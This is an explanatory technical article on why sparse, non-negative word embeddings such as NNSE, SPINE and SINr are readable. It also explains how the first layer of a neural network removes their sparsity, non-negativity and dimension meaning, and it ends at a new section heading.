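# Why sparse non-negative word embeddings stop being readable inside neural networks

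## Word embeddings, their dimensions and the layers that read them

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that stands for a word inside a model. Programs compute these vectors from large collections of text by recording which words occur near each other, on the assumption that words with similar surroundings have similar meanings. Words with related meanings end up with vectors close together. Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, note that researchers then feed the vectors to classifiers, mostly neural networks, for tasks such as finding names in a text or judging the sentiment of a review.

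A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a dimension shared by all words. In most embeddings, a single dimension has no meaning a person could name. A smaller family of methods produces vectors in which most values are zero, no value is negative, and each dimension corresponds to a theme that people recognise. When such a vector enters an ordinary neural network, it usually loses these three properties within the first few operations.

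A toy embedding with invented values shows the properties at stake. It has three words and six dimensions:

| | place | animal | food | sport | pet | law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| salmon | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stadium | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The vectors are sparse (most of their values are exactly zero) and non-negative (no value is below zero). Density is the share of nonzero values, here two out of six for every word. Real sparse embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a much lower density.

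A dimension is readable if the words that score highest on it share a recognisable meaning. With a full vocabulary, the top of the "animal" column might hold horse, owl and dog. Researchers check this with the word intrusion test, in which people try to spot the one word that doesn't belong among a dimension's top words. Once the columns have names, each word's row is easy to read too. For example, the row for salmon has non-zero values only in the "food" and "animal" columns.

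### Why a few positive values

The case for sparse and non-negative vectors comes from psychology. In a feature-norming study, researchers give people a word and ask them to list its properties. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, noted that the combined lists contain only about 10 to 20 properties for a concrete concept, with little overlap between distant topics. People would waste effort by storing the fact that dogs have no wheels. Murphy and colleagues therefore argued that a plausible representation of meaning should hold only positive facts, draw on a wide range of features, and use few of them for any one word. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, give the example of Pittsburgh. A description might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but adding that the Statue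 of Liberty is not there would be redundant.

People seem to describe a concept by listing a small number of features it has, and rarely ones it lacks. For *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (2013), Devereux, Tyler and colleagues showed each concept to 30 people and asked them each for at least five features. In their sample of answers for "turtle", 23 people wrote that it has a shell and 18 that it swims. The only negation in the sample came from one person, who wrote that it is not dangerous. Counting only features that at least five people had produced, the average was 14.4 features per concept, compared with 12.2 in an earlier, widely used collection, across the 415 concepts that appear in both.

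Those averages are small compared with the total number of features. Antal and de Almeida (2026), in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, count about 2,725 distinct feature labels in the Cambridge norms and 2,526 in the earlier set, so a typical concept has a non-zero value in roughly half a percent of the columns. Vinson and Vigliocco (2008), in *Semantic feature production norms for a large set of objects and events*, built a denser table for 456 nouns and verbs. It had 1,029 features, and a word typically had between 25 and 32 of them, or about 3%.

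But people list far fewer features than they know. Most mention a long neck for giraffes and swans and for little else, yet when asked they agree that a beer bottle and a cello have one too. For *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) collected ordinary lists, which averaged about 20 features per concept, and then had language models judge every pairing of a concept with one of some 8,200 features. They chose the models by comparing the models' answers with human judgements on 6,122 pairs on which all the human judges agreed. The count rose to about 700 features per concept, which raises the density, the share of all the features that an average concept has, from about 0.25% to 8.5%. Some of the additions may be false positives, as the researchers acknowledge, but the models separated true from false pairs well in the comparison with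 people.

So the vectors stay sparse even when every true feature counts, though much less sparse than the spontaneous lists suggest. The evidence on negative features is even weaker, because the Cambridge form offered "is", "has", "does", "made of" and an open option, but no preset "is not". People do mention absences when they are useful. Haagmans and Krahmer found that speakers single out an object with phrases like "the marker without a cap", almost always together with other properties. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* also warns against treating property norms as a literal record of what is in the mind. The norms support the modest claim that people naturally describe things by listing a few features that are present, which is probably enough for making vectors readable.

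### Readability belongs to the axes

The numbers in a vector depend on the chosen set of axes, called a basis. Rotating the grid on a map by 30 degrees gives the towns new coordinates but leaves the distances between them unchanged. Rotating the axes has the same effect on word vectors, however many dimensions they have.

The next table shows one rotation of the toy embedding. Each new dimension is the sum of five old ones, some with a minus sign, divided by √5 so that the vectors keep their lengths.

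| New dimension | Sum, before division by √5 | dog | salmon | stadium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | animal + food + sport + pet + law | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 2 | place + food − sport − pet + law | −0.27 | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| 3 | place + animal + sport − pet − law | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 4 | place − animal + food + pet − law | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 5 | −place + animal + food − sport − law | 0.36 | 0.63 | −0.63 |
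| 6 | place + animal − food − sport + pet | 0.63 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

After the rotation, dog and salmon are still 1.02 apart, and stadium is still 1.41 from each of them. Any rotation preserves these distances, because a rotation matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. The inner product of two rotated vectors, (Qx)ᵀ(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy, therefore equals the original, xᵀy, and lengths, angles and distances all follow from inner products. But none of the values is zero any more, six of the eighteen are negative, and nobody could say what dimension 4 represents.

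Murphy and colleagues found the same thing with real data. They compressed co-occurrence counts with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of reducing a large table to fewer columns. The resulting vectors placed similar words close together, but their individual dimensions were unreadable. The nearest neighbours of "pear" were mango, plum, cranberry, blueberry and melon, yet the dimension on which "pear" scored highest had "action", "records" and "government" among its top words.

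Nothing in the objectives of ordinary word embedding methods favors readable axes. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show why for three of the best known, LSA, word2vec and GloVe. Each method searches for a matrix V of word vectors and a matrix U of context vectors, and scores them only through the product UV. For any invertible matrix C, (UC⁻¹)(CV) equals UV, so the vectors CV fit the text exactly as well as V. If C is a rotation, it preserves the cosines between word vectors, which are the usual measure of word similarity; most other choices of C change them. The solution a method finds depends partly on chance. *Word Embeddings* (2020) describes the embedding space as randomly oriented on every training run, and *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) notes that a meaning found for one component may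 be gone after retraining.

*On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) treats two embeddings as "essentially identical" when a rotation turns one into the other. They are equivalent for any task that uses only distances and angles, but not for a person who wants to read the columns, because rotation changes the values in them. A well-chosen rotation can also make unreadable dimensions readable without losing any information, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes.

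*Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) advises against interpreting single coordinate values, since rotating them leaves a model's predictions unchanged. This advice is sound when training does not favour particular axes. Sparse non-negative methods do favour particular axes, because they penalise non-zero values and forbid negative ones. Most rotations of a good solution would break those rules, as the second toy table does.

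### What one layer computes

A neural network consists of layers, and a typical layer does two things in turn. It first applies an affine map, Wx + b: it multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W and adds a bias vector b. Then it passes each resulting number through an activation function f, which is non-linear. The whole layer is

h = f(Wx + b).

Each entry of h is a hidden unit. Hidden unit j equals f(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + bⱼ), so in the toy case it can combine place, animal, food, sport, pet and law. Training sets the weights and biases. It may also adjust the embedding, unless the builder freezes it (keeps it unchanged during training).

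Five activation functions cover most networks. In the last row, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Function | Formula | At −1 | At 0 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| tanh | (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| softplus | ln(1 + eˣ) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 |

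The choice of activation function matters when an embedding needs exact zeros. Subramanian and colleagues needed a network whose hidden units would form a sparse embedding. They rejected the sigmoid because it approaches zero but never reaches it, and used a variant of ReLU instead.

The affine map works whether or not its input is readable. In a thought experiment, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) multiplies every word vector x by a random invertible matrix M, and the weights W that follow by M⁻¹. The layer then computes WM⁻¹Mx, which equals Wx, so every hidden unit and every prediction stays the same, although the dimensions of the embedding are entirely different.

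A readable embedding is only the network's input. Explaining a prediction in terms of its dimensions ("the model chose this label because the word is a food") requires tracing the later steps back to the dimension for food, which is hard when a hidden unit sums over hundreds of dimensions. *A machine learning framework for interpretable predictions in patient pathways* (2024) shows how to keep inputs traceable in a different setting, predicting which patients with symptoms of sepsis will need intensive care. An ordinary LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step, lets all its input features interact. The modified version applies masks to the weight matrices so that each feature passes through the network separately and every internal value still corresponds to one named input.

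### Three kinds of loss

A layer can damage a readable vector in three ways, which are easy to confuse. It can make the vector dense or introduce negative values. It can destroy the meaning of single dimensions, so that a dimension's top words no longer have anything in common. Or it can destroy information, so that no method could recover the original vector from the new one.

Any of these can happen alone. Subtracting 0.1 from every value in the first toy table turns "dog" into (−0.1, 0.7, −0.1, −0.1, 0.5, −0.1). The zeros are gone and most values are negative, but the words keep the same order in the "animal" column, and adding 0.1 to every value restores the original table.

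Removing only the meaning of the dimensions takes a more unusual operation. Suppose someone replaces each word's vector with an arbitrary code of two ones and four zeros: dog gets ones in positions 1 and 4, salmon in 3 and 6, and stadium in 1 and 6. The codes are non-negative and as sparse as the old vectors. They also preserve all the information, since each word has its own code and a lookup table can recover the old vector. But position 1 now groups dogs with stadiums. Real networks contain hidden units somewhat like this, which Elhage and colleagues call polysemantic because they respond to several unrelated things.

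Setting the "pet" column to zero for every word loses information, but the other five dimensions keep their meanings and the vectors become sparser. The vector for "wolf", which has 0.8 on "animal" and zero elsewhere, can then no longer be distinguished from the vector for "dog".

The rotation in the second table removed the zeros, the sign pattern and the meaning of the dimensions but kept all the information. Murphy and colleagues similarly describe their sparse embedding as an alternative coding of what their SVD vectors contain, spread differently over the dimensions, and the two embeddings reached similar peak scores on word-similarity tests. Neither a high task score nor a large number of zeros is therefore evidence that single dimensions are readable.

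## How sparse non-negative embeddings are made and tested

Some readable embeddings start from counts of how often words occur together. Others start from a dense embedding, such as word2vec or GloVe, and rewrite it on new axes. In most of these methods, the rules that produce zeros and exclude negative values also determine where the axes lie. Researchers test separately whether people can read the resulting dimensions, usually with the word intrusion test.

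### Factorising word counts

Murphy and colleagues' Non-Negative Sparse Embedding (NNSE) starts from two tables of counts. One records the grammatical relations each word takes part in across 16 billion words of web text, and the other records which of 10 million web documents the word appears in. The researchers replaced each count with a measure of how much more often the word occurs with that relation or document than chance predicts, or with zero if it occurs less often than chance predicts. They then used SVD to compress each table to 1,000 columns, giving 2,000 input values for each of 35,560 words.

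NNSE approximates this input table X by the product of two matrices, A and D. A holds the new word vectors, also called codes. D is a dictionary with one row per new dimension, and each row is a direction in the old space. A word's code lists how much of each direction to add up to get back something close to the word's old vector. The method looks for the A and D that minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖Xᵢ − AᵢD‖² + λ‖Aᵢ‖₁ ),

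where Xᵢ and Aᵢ are the old and new vectors of word i. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, an L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values in the code multiplied by a constant λ, here 0.05. No value in A may be negative, and no row of D may be longer than 1. Without that length limit, doubling D and halving A would leave the reconstruction unchanged and halve the penalty. The dictionary itself may contain negative values.

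The L1 penalty produces exact zeros, as a case with one dictionary row shows. Let d be a row of length 1 and c its inner product with the word's vector x. The best non-negative amount a minimises ‖x − ad‖² + λa, and the solution is

a = max(0, c − λ/2).

With λ at 0.05, a match of 0.8 gives an amount of 0.775, while a match of 0.02 or −0.3 gives exactly zero. A squared penalty, λa², would shrink a positive match to c/(1 + λ), which is never zero. When many rows overlap, the amounts depend on one another and there is no such simple formula. The problem is convex (it has no false minima) in A alone and in D alone, but not in both together, so the algorithm alternates between improving A and improving D.

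With 1,000 dimensions, a word had a non-zero value in 51.1 of them on average. Murphy and colleagues report that 99.95% of the values in this version are zeros, but 51.1 out of 1,000 leaves about 94.9%, so the printed figure is probably an error. With only 50 dimensions, a word had non-zero values in 9, a much higher share, and Murphy and colleagues suspect that each dimension then has to cover several concepts.

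The strongest SVD dimension for "pear" was unreadable. In NNSE, "pear" scored 0.84 on a dimension whose top words were raspberry, peach, pear and mango, 0.25 on one with plural fruit names, and 0.10 on one with trees such as birch and fir.

### What fixes the axes

Plain factorisation of X into A and D leaves the axes free to rotate, as in LSA, word2vec and GloVe. A penalty on the squared values of the codes wouldn't prevent this, because rotation preserves the length of every vector.

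Rotation changes the L1 penalty. The absolute values of the vector (1, 0) add up to 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), whose absolute values add up to 1.41. In the toy embedding of dog, salmon and stadium, the total is 4.2 on the named axes and about 6.2 after the rotation shown earlier. An L1 penalty therefore favours the named axes, even though both versions reconstruct the data equally well.

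The sign constraint removes most of the remaining rotations. Suppose every dimension has a word whose vector is positive in that dimension and zero in all others. A rotation matrix that keeps all these words non-negative must have only non-negative entries. Its columns are also at right angles to one another, which for non-negative columns means that no two are non-zero in the same position. Each column therefore has exactly one non-zero entry, so the matrix can only reorder the dimensions. Real vocabularies have such words only approximately, but the more words lie close to a single axis, the less the embedding can be rotated without making some values negative.

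The sign constraint alone would still allow other changes of axes. Adding half of the "animal" column to the "pet" column keeps the toy embedding non-negative, and a dictionary with negative values can exactly offset the change. But salmon would then have a "pet" value of 0.3, and the sum of the absolute values would rise from 4.2 to 4.9. The L1 penalty discourages this mixing, so NNSE needs both the penalty and the sign constraint.

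### Rewriting an existing embedding

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied a similar objective to dense vectors that other methods had already produced. For a dense vector xᵢ, they looked for a code aᵢ and a dictionary D that minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ ) + τ‖D‖².

The term with τ keeps the dictionary's values small, which serves the same purpose as the length limit in NNSE. "Overcomplete" means that the codes are longer than the vectors they replace. For example, 300-dimensional GloVe vectors became 3,000-dimensional codes in which 91% of the values were zero. Ordinary gradient steps rarely make a value exactly zero, so Faruqui and colleagues used an algorithm that keeps a running average of each value's gradient and sets the value to zero whenever that average is no larger than λ.

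Their basic version allows negative codes. They also describe a non-negative version, in which the constraint almost certainly applies only to the codes, as in NNSE. The paper's text describes it this way, but the printed formula also requires every dictionary entry to be zero or more. The update rule matches the text, since it resets negative code values to zero and the paper describes no such step for the dictionary. GloVe and word2vec vectors also contain many negative values, which can't be reproduced by adding non-negative dictionary entries in non-negative amounts.

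SPINE (Subramanian et al.) also starts from GloVe or word2vec vectors, but it computes the codes with an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a hidden layer. An affine map and an activation function turn the 300 input values into 1,000 hidden-layer values, and a second affine map turns these back into 300. After training, the hidden-layer values are the word's new embedding. Adding random noise to the input during training makes the codes more robust, and it also made them 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

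The training objective adds up three losses with equal weight. The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between a word's vector and the rebuilt one. The average sparsity loss limits how active each hidden unit h is over the whole vocabulary:

Σₕ max(0, ρₕ − 0.15)²,

where ρₕ is the unit's average output. Units whose average stays at or below 0.15 cost nothing.

This limit doesn't guarantee any zeros. A unit that outputs 0.15 for every word satisfies it and says nothing about any of them. Subramanian and colleagues therefore added a partial sparsity loss, the average over all words of

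Σₕ zₕ(1 − zₕ),

where zₕ is the unit's output for the word. It is zero when the output is exactly 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5. The unit stuck at 0.15 now costs 0.1275 per word, while a unit that outputs 1 for 15% of the words and 0 for the rest costs nothing. At similar reconstruction error, this term raised sparsity by 22% on GloVe and by 67% on word2vec.

The partial sparsity loss works only for outputs between 0 and 1. An output of 3 would add 3 × (1 − 3) = −6 to the loss, so training would favor large values. SPINE therefore uses a ReLU capped at 1. The cap and the losses act on each unit separately, so rotating the hidden units would change both the outputs and the losses.

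Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty in place of the two sparsity losses, but producing coherent dimensions took a coefficient so large that reconstruction suffered. The L1 penalty also does not depend on how the zeros are spread across dimensions. In an embedding with two dimensions, the penalty is the same whether one dimension is zero for every word or each is zero for half of them. The average sparsity loss distinguishes the two cases because it sets a limit for each dimension.

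### Dimensions from word communities and from single words

SINr, the method of Prouteau and colleagues, needs no sparsity penalty. It treats the vocabulary as a network in which each word is a node and each link carries the number of times two words occur together. After removing links between words that meet less often than chance predicts, it runs the Louvain algorithm, which groups the nodes into communities with many links inside and few between them. Each community becomes one dimension. The value of word u on dimension i is

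NRᵢ(u) = dᵢ(u) / d(u),

where d(u) is the total weight of the word's links and dᵢ(u) the weight of those that lead into community i. To take an invented case, suppose the links of "salmon" have a total weight of 200, with 120 going to a community of food words, 60 to animals and 20 to rivers. Its values on these dimensions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and all the others are zero.

Every value is a share of a whole, so none can be negative, and most are zero because most words have no links to most communities. The communities also fix the axes, since each dimension refers to a definite list of words. On the 100-million-word British National Corpus, SINr produced 8,454 dimensions. The word "mint" scored highest on a dimension of cooking terms, followed by one of guitar brands and one about minting coins. The guitar brands appear because the corpus includes classified ads for instruments in mint condition.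 The whole procedure took 571 seconds of processor time, compared with about 130,000 for SPINE.

In *Word Equations*, Templeton (2021) named every dimension in advance. The method uses the same kind of objective as Faruqui and colleagues, but instead of learning the dictionary, it uses the dense vectors of 3,000 ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives as the rows. Each word is then approximated by a weighted sum of other words. One example begins carbon = 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood. Templeton chose the 3,000 words one at a time from about 11,000 candidates, favouring those similar to much of the vocabulary but unlike the ones already chosen. Eleven further dimensions capture properties such as part of speech, tense and capitalisation, to keep grammar out of the others.

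These vectors are sparse but not non-negative. "Carbon" has −0.38 for capitalisation, and "tornado" has −0.10 for "ports", which few people would mention when describing a tornado. The names can mislead too. The five highest-scoring words on the dimension named "shall" were henceforth, herein, hereafter, thereof and hereby, so the dimension stands for a legal or archaic tone. Still, the named dimensions make it easy to read the weights of a simple linear classifier, which is what Templeton built the vectors for.

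The sparser codes also lose information. Templeton tested this with analogies of the form "man is to king as woman is to what?". Accuracy was 88% with the original dense vectors, 83% with dense vectors rebuilt from codes with 127 non-zero values, and 33% with those rebuilt from codes with 20.

### The word intrusion test

The intruder in a word intrusion test has a low value on the dimension being tested but a high value on another, so people can't spot it merely because it is rare or odd. One set Murphy and colleagues used was bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly and toilet, with "quickly" as the intruder.

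Subramanian and colleagues showed workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk four top words from a dimension and one intruder, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. They compared six embeddings: the original GloVe and word2vec vectors, and the versions that SPINE and Faruqui's method made from each. They tested 300 dimensions per embedding, and three workers answered each question, for 5,400 answers in all. They used the majority answer, or picked one at random when all three workers disagreed. The table gives the percentage of intruders found.

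| Starting vectors | Original | Faruqui's method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97 | 28.18 | 68.35 |
| word2vec | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |

The original vectors score barely better than guessing. With SPINE's vectors, all three workers gave the same answer to nearly half the questions, compared with about a fifth for the original vectors. SPINE's vectors did about as well as the originals on most of the classification tasks Subramanian and colleagues tried.

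The comparison with Faruqui's method is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Subramanian and colleagues gave that method 1,000 dimensions to match SPINE, although Faruqui and colleagues had settled on 3,000 for GloVe. Subramanian and colleagues also tuned SPINE on an automatic measure of how well a dimension's top words go together, which is close to what the intrusion test measures. Faruqui and colleagues had tuned their method on word similarity. In Templeton's intrusion test, people found 77% of the intruders with 3,000-dimensional codes that Faruqui's method made from FastText, another dense embedding. They found 31% with FastText itself and 80% with Templeton's vectors, or 84% when they also saw the dimension's name.

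The same method scored 28%, 42% and 77%, depending on the starting vectors, the number of dimensions and the words included in the test. Scores for dense vectors also vary widely. In the test by Faruqui and colleagues, dense vectors scored 57% and sparse ones 71%. But they tested only the dimensions on which words differ most, and the sparse vectors included negative values, so the result is not evidence for non-negativity. In the test by Murphy and colleagues, sparse NNSE vectors scored 92% and dense SVD vectors 46%, both with 300 dimensions. Comparing scores between tests tells us little, but comparisons within a single test are informative, and in each of these the sparse vectors beat the dense ones.

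*Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?* (Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues, 2022) reports lower scores on a harder test. SPINE and SINr were trained on French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words, whereas Subramanian and colleagues had used the 15,000 most frequent words. Nineteen master's students in language processing made 1,881 judgements on sets of three top words and an intruder. They could name the intruder, say they were unsure between two words, or say that all four belonged together.

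| | SPINE | SINr, 22,807 dimensions | SINr, 4,708 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder | 36% | 31% | 35% |
| Found it or hesitated between it and another word | 56% | 53% | 60% |
| Saw no consistency among the words | 19% | 14% | 15% |

SPINE fell from about 75% to 36%, although the additional answer options account for part of the difference. Three top words also give people less information than four, and a dimension's top words are more likely to be rare when the vocabulary is this large. All three students who annotated a set gave the same answer in only 17% of cases.

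In their later paper, Prouteau and colleagues compare SINr's score of 62% with the 26% that word2vec scored in the English test. The 62% includes hesitations and cases in which annotators thought all four words belonged together. The SINr figure most comparable to the English score is 35%, which gives SINr a much smaller lead, and the two scores come from different languages and vocabularies.

### How many dimensions one word may use

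The intrusion test checks one dimension at a time, but a reader has to consider all of a word's active dimensions together to understand its vector. In the 3,000-dimensional GloVe codes of Faruqui and colleagues, about 270 values per word are nonzero, too many for a reader to keep in mind even if every dimension had a clear theme.

In *Sparser is better*, Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023) proposed using about ten active dimensions per word, close to the number of features people list for a concept and the number of items they can hold in memory. They took SPINE, SINr and word2vec vectors and kept only each word's strongest values, reducing the number kept from 250 to 10 and setting the rest to zero. Then they checked how well the similarities between vectors matched human ratings of word similarity.

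Vectors cut to as few as 50 values per word scored close to the full vectors, and SINr's scores even improved, perhaps because its small values are mostly noise. Scores dropped at ten values per word, though the vectors kept a good part of their information. Replacing every remaining value with 1 lowered the scores of SPINE and SINr a little further.

Word2vec also still performed well with 50 values per word, which surprised Guillot and colleagues, but this did not make its dimensions more readable. Its performance fell sharply when they replaced its values with 1, because this removed the signs and sizes that its dense vectors depend on.

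### Sparse, non-negative and still hard to read

Neither the L1 penalty nor the sign constraint takes meaning into account. They favour axes that allow short descriptions, and such axes need not match the categories people use. In the toy embedding, the named axes give an absolute sum of 4.2. The sum falls to about 3.4, with no negative values, if one axis points straight at "dog", one straight at "stadium", and one at whatever "salmon" has that "dog" lacks. With only three words, the penalty is therefore lower with an axis for each word than with the themes of food, sport and pets. Themes reduce the penalty only when many words share them, which is presumably why the methods find them in large vocabularies. In the extreme case, which Subramanian and colleagues note, an embedding with as many dimensions as words could give each word its own dimension, making it perfectly readable but of little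 use.

The intrusion scores support the same conclusion. Subramanian and colleagues describe the codes from Faruqui's method as sparse and non-negative, yet when the codes were made from GloVe vectors, people found only 28% of the intruders, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. One of the most active dimensions for "internet" had the top words sandwiches, downloads, mobility, itunes and amazon. SPINE's codes are also sparse and non-negative but score much higher, so something else in its design or tuning must matter as well.

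In *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings*, Balogh, Berend and colleagues tested whether sparsity and meaning are linked, without using human judges. They compared sparse dimensions with ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday facts such as "lemon has the property sour". They made 1,000 dimensions from GloVe vectors in three ways: with an objective like that of NNSE, with the centres of word clusters as the dictionary, and with actual word vectors that point in nearly unrelated directions as the dictionary. They then assigned each dimension the ConceptNet concept whose words overlapped most, relative to chance, with the words active on it, or no concept if no overlap was better than chance. They checked the matches on words they had not used to assign the concepts.

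Balogh and colleagues also measured how many steps separate words in ConceptNet's network of facts. Words with high values on the same dimension were closer to each other than words with a value of zero there. This supports the view that sparse dimensions follow real relations between words, and the test covers far more words than human judges could rate. But it is a fairly weak test, because words with a value of zero are mostly a random sample of the vocabulary. A dimension that mixed fruit with football could still pass. The result is consistent with most dimensions having some semantic content, but not all having a theme that a person could name.

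The dimensions also depend on the training run. The training objectives of NNSE, Faruqui's method and autoencoders have many local minima, so a different random start can lead to different dimensions. Prouteau and colleagues trained word2vec, SPINE and SINr ten times each on the same text and compared the nearest neighbours of every word between runs. With word2vec, between 38% and 50% of the neighbours changed. With SPINE, the figure was mostly above 80%, probably in part because SPINE starts from word2vec vectors that already vary. Rotating the vectors or reordering their dimensions preserves distances, so neither can explain these changes.

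SINr was the most stable of the three. Its only random element is the order in which the Louvain algorithm visits the words, and the communities from different runs were nearly identical, with an average agreement of about 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the instability between runs doesn't show up in similarity scores. Guillot and colleagues found that SPINE's score on a standard set of 3,000 word pairs had a standard deviation of only 0.006 over ten runs on the British National Corpus.

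Instability between runs limits what a reader can conclude from the dimensions. Those of a single run can still be readable, and the intrusion test examines only a single run. But a theme that appears in one SPINE embedding may be missing from the next, so it is weak evidence about the language or the corpus. Anyone who labels the dimensions by hand also has to keep that embedding, because the labels won't carry over to a retrained one.

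## What the first layer does to a sparse non-negative vector

People often explain the opacity of neural networks by their non-linearity. Templeton named every dimension of a word embedding, then trained only logistic regression models on the vectors because neural models "do not directly produce interpretable coefficients". The largest weights in the film review model were easy to interpret: −157 for "dreadful", −153 for "horrible" and +150 for "fabulous". A neural network trained on the same vectors has no such list of weights.

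A layer computes f(Wx + b), so either the affine map Wx + b or the activation function f could make the embedding x hard to read. The affine map usually removes the zeros and introduces negative values. The activation function often preserves zeros and signs, but it makes the effect of one dimension depend on the values of the others.

### Activation functions without a weight matrix

On the axes of the toy embedding (place, animal, food, sport, pet and law), the vector x = (0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0.4, 0) could stand for "horse", with 0.9 on "animal" and 0.4 on "pet". The table shows the result of applying each activation function directly to x.

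| Function | Result |
|---|---|
| ReLU | (0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0.4, 0) |
| tanh | (0, 0.72, 0, 0, 0.38, 0) |
| GELU | (0, 0.73, 0, 0, 0.26, 0) |
| sigmoid | (0.5, 0.71, 0.5, 0.5, 0.60, 0.5) |
| softplus | (0.69, 1.24, 0.69, 0.69, 0.91, 0.69) |

ReLU changes only negative numbers, so it leaves a non-negative vector unchanged. Tanh and GELU change the sizes of the positive values but keep them positive and leave the zeros at zero. The sigmoid and softplus turn every zero into a positive number. An NNSE vector with 51 non-zero values out of 1,000 would have 949 values of exactly 0.5 after a sigmoid.

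Even the sigmoid and softplus leave the dimensions readable. All five functions increase over the non-negative numbers, so the words keep their order on every dimension, and a word intrusion test would use the same top words as before. Different non-negative inputs also always give different outputs, so no information is lost. Tanh squeezes large values together (3 becomes 0.995 and 4 becomes 0.999), so heavy rounding could erase the differences between them.

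So non-linearity alone does not erase the three properties. In an ordinary network, though, the activation function acts on Wx + b rather than directly on the embedding x.

### The worked example with a weight matrix

Suppose the layer has four hidden units and no bias. Only the weight columns for "animal" and "pet" affect the output for "horse", since the layer multiplies all the other columns by zero. Let the "animal" column be (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.6) and the "pet" column be (−0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0.4).

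| Hidden unit | 0.9 × animal weight | 0.4 × pet weight | Sum | After tanh | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.08 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 2 | −0.27 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 4 | −0.54 | 0.16 | −0.38 | −0.36 | 0 |

The input has two non-zero values out of six, while the product Wx has four out of four, one of them negative. Multiplying by the matrix therefore removes both sparsity and non-negativity before the activation function is applied. Tanh keeps all four values non-zero and preserves their signs. ReLU replaces the negative value with zero, which in this example restores non-negativity and some of the sparsity.

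Small values also mean something different after the first layer. In the embedding, a zero on "pet" meant the word had nothing to do with pets. Unit 2 is close to zero for "horse" because two sizeable contributions, −0.27 and 0.28, nearly cancel. Unit 4 is zero because its sum was negative, and ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, whatever its size.

Adding a bias can also make the zeros nonzero, but a bias alone leaves the dimensions readable, as subtracting 0.1 from every entry in the toy table did.

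Real weight matrices are dense, like the one in the example. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, note that the weights of a neural network are generally non-zero. Training usually starts from random numbers, which have practically no chance of being exactly zero. With non-zero weights, a single active input dimension gives every hidden unit a non-zero sum. For an NNSE word, each sum adds up about 51 weighted values, and if positive and negative weights are equally likely, about half of the sums are negative.

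### Matrices that never add non-zero values

A matrix M preserves the sparsity of every non-negative input if and only if each column of M has at most one non-zero entry. Preserving sparsity here means that multiplying by M does not increase the number of non-zero values.

Suppose multiplying by M never increases the number of non-zero values. The input with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere has one non-zero value, and multiplying it by M gives column j of M. Column j therefore has at most one non-zero entry, for every j.

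For the converse, suppose each column has at most one non-zero entry. The product Mx is a sum of columns, each multiplied by the matching value of x, and only the non-zero values of x contribute a term. With k non-zero values there are k terms, each non-zero in at most one position, so the sum can be non-zero in at most k positions. ∎

Mx is non-negative for every non-negative x exactly when all the entries of M are non-negative. If M has a negative entry, the one-hot input that selects its column produces an output with a negative entry.

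There is little that a matrix with at most one non-zero entry per column can do to a dimension:

- It can rescale the dimension, for example by doubling every "animal" value. A negative entry also flips the sign.
- It can relabel it, by moving "animal" from position 2 to position 5.
- It can merge it with others, by sending both "animal" and "pet" to the same position.
- It can drop it, if the whole column is zero.

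Merging dimensions can join unrelated themes, and it loses information because many pairs of values have the same sum. A square matrix that keeps both the sparsity and all the information must map each input dimension to its own output dimension, so it can only reorder and rescale the dimensions. Such a layer could not combine evidence from different dimensions.

A weaker condition than the one in this result still limits how many hidden units any input can activate. If each column has at most s non-zero entries, an input with k non-zero values produces at most s × k non-zero outputs. With three non-zero weights per dimension, a word with 51 active dimensions could reach up to 153 hidden units, which is sparse in a layer of several thousand but not in one of 200.

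### Why ReLU output can be sparse without being readable

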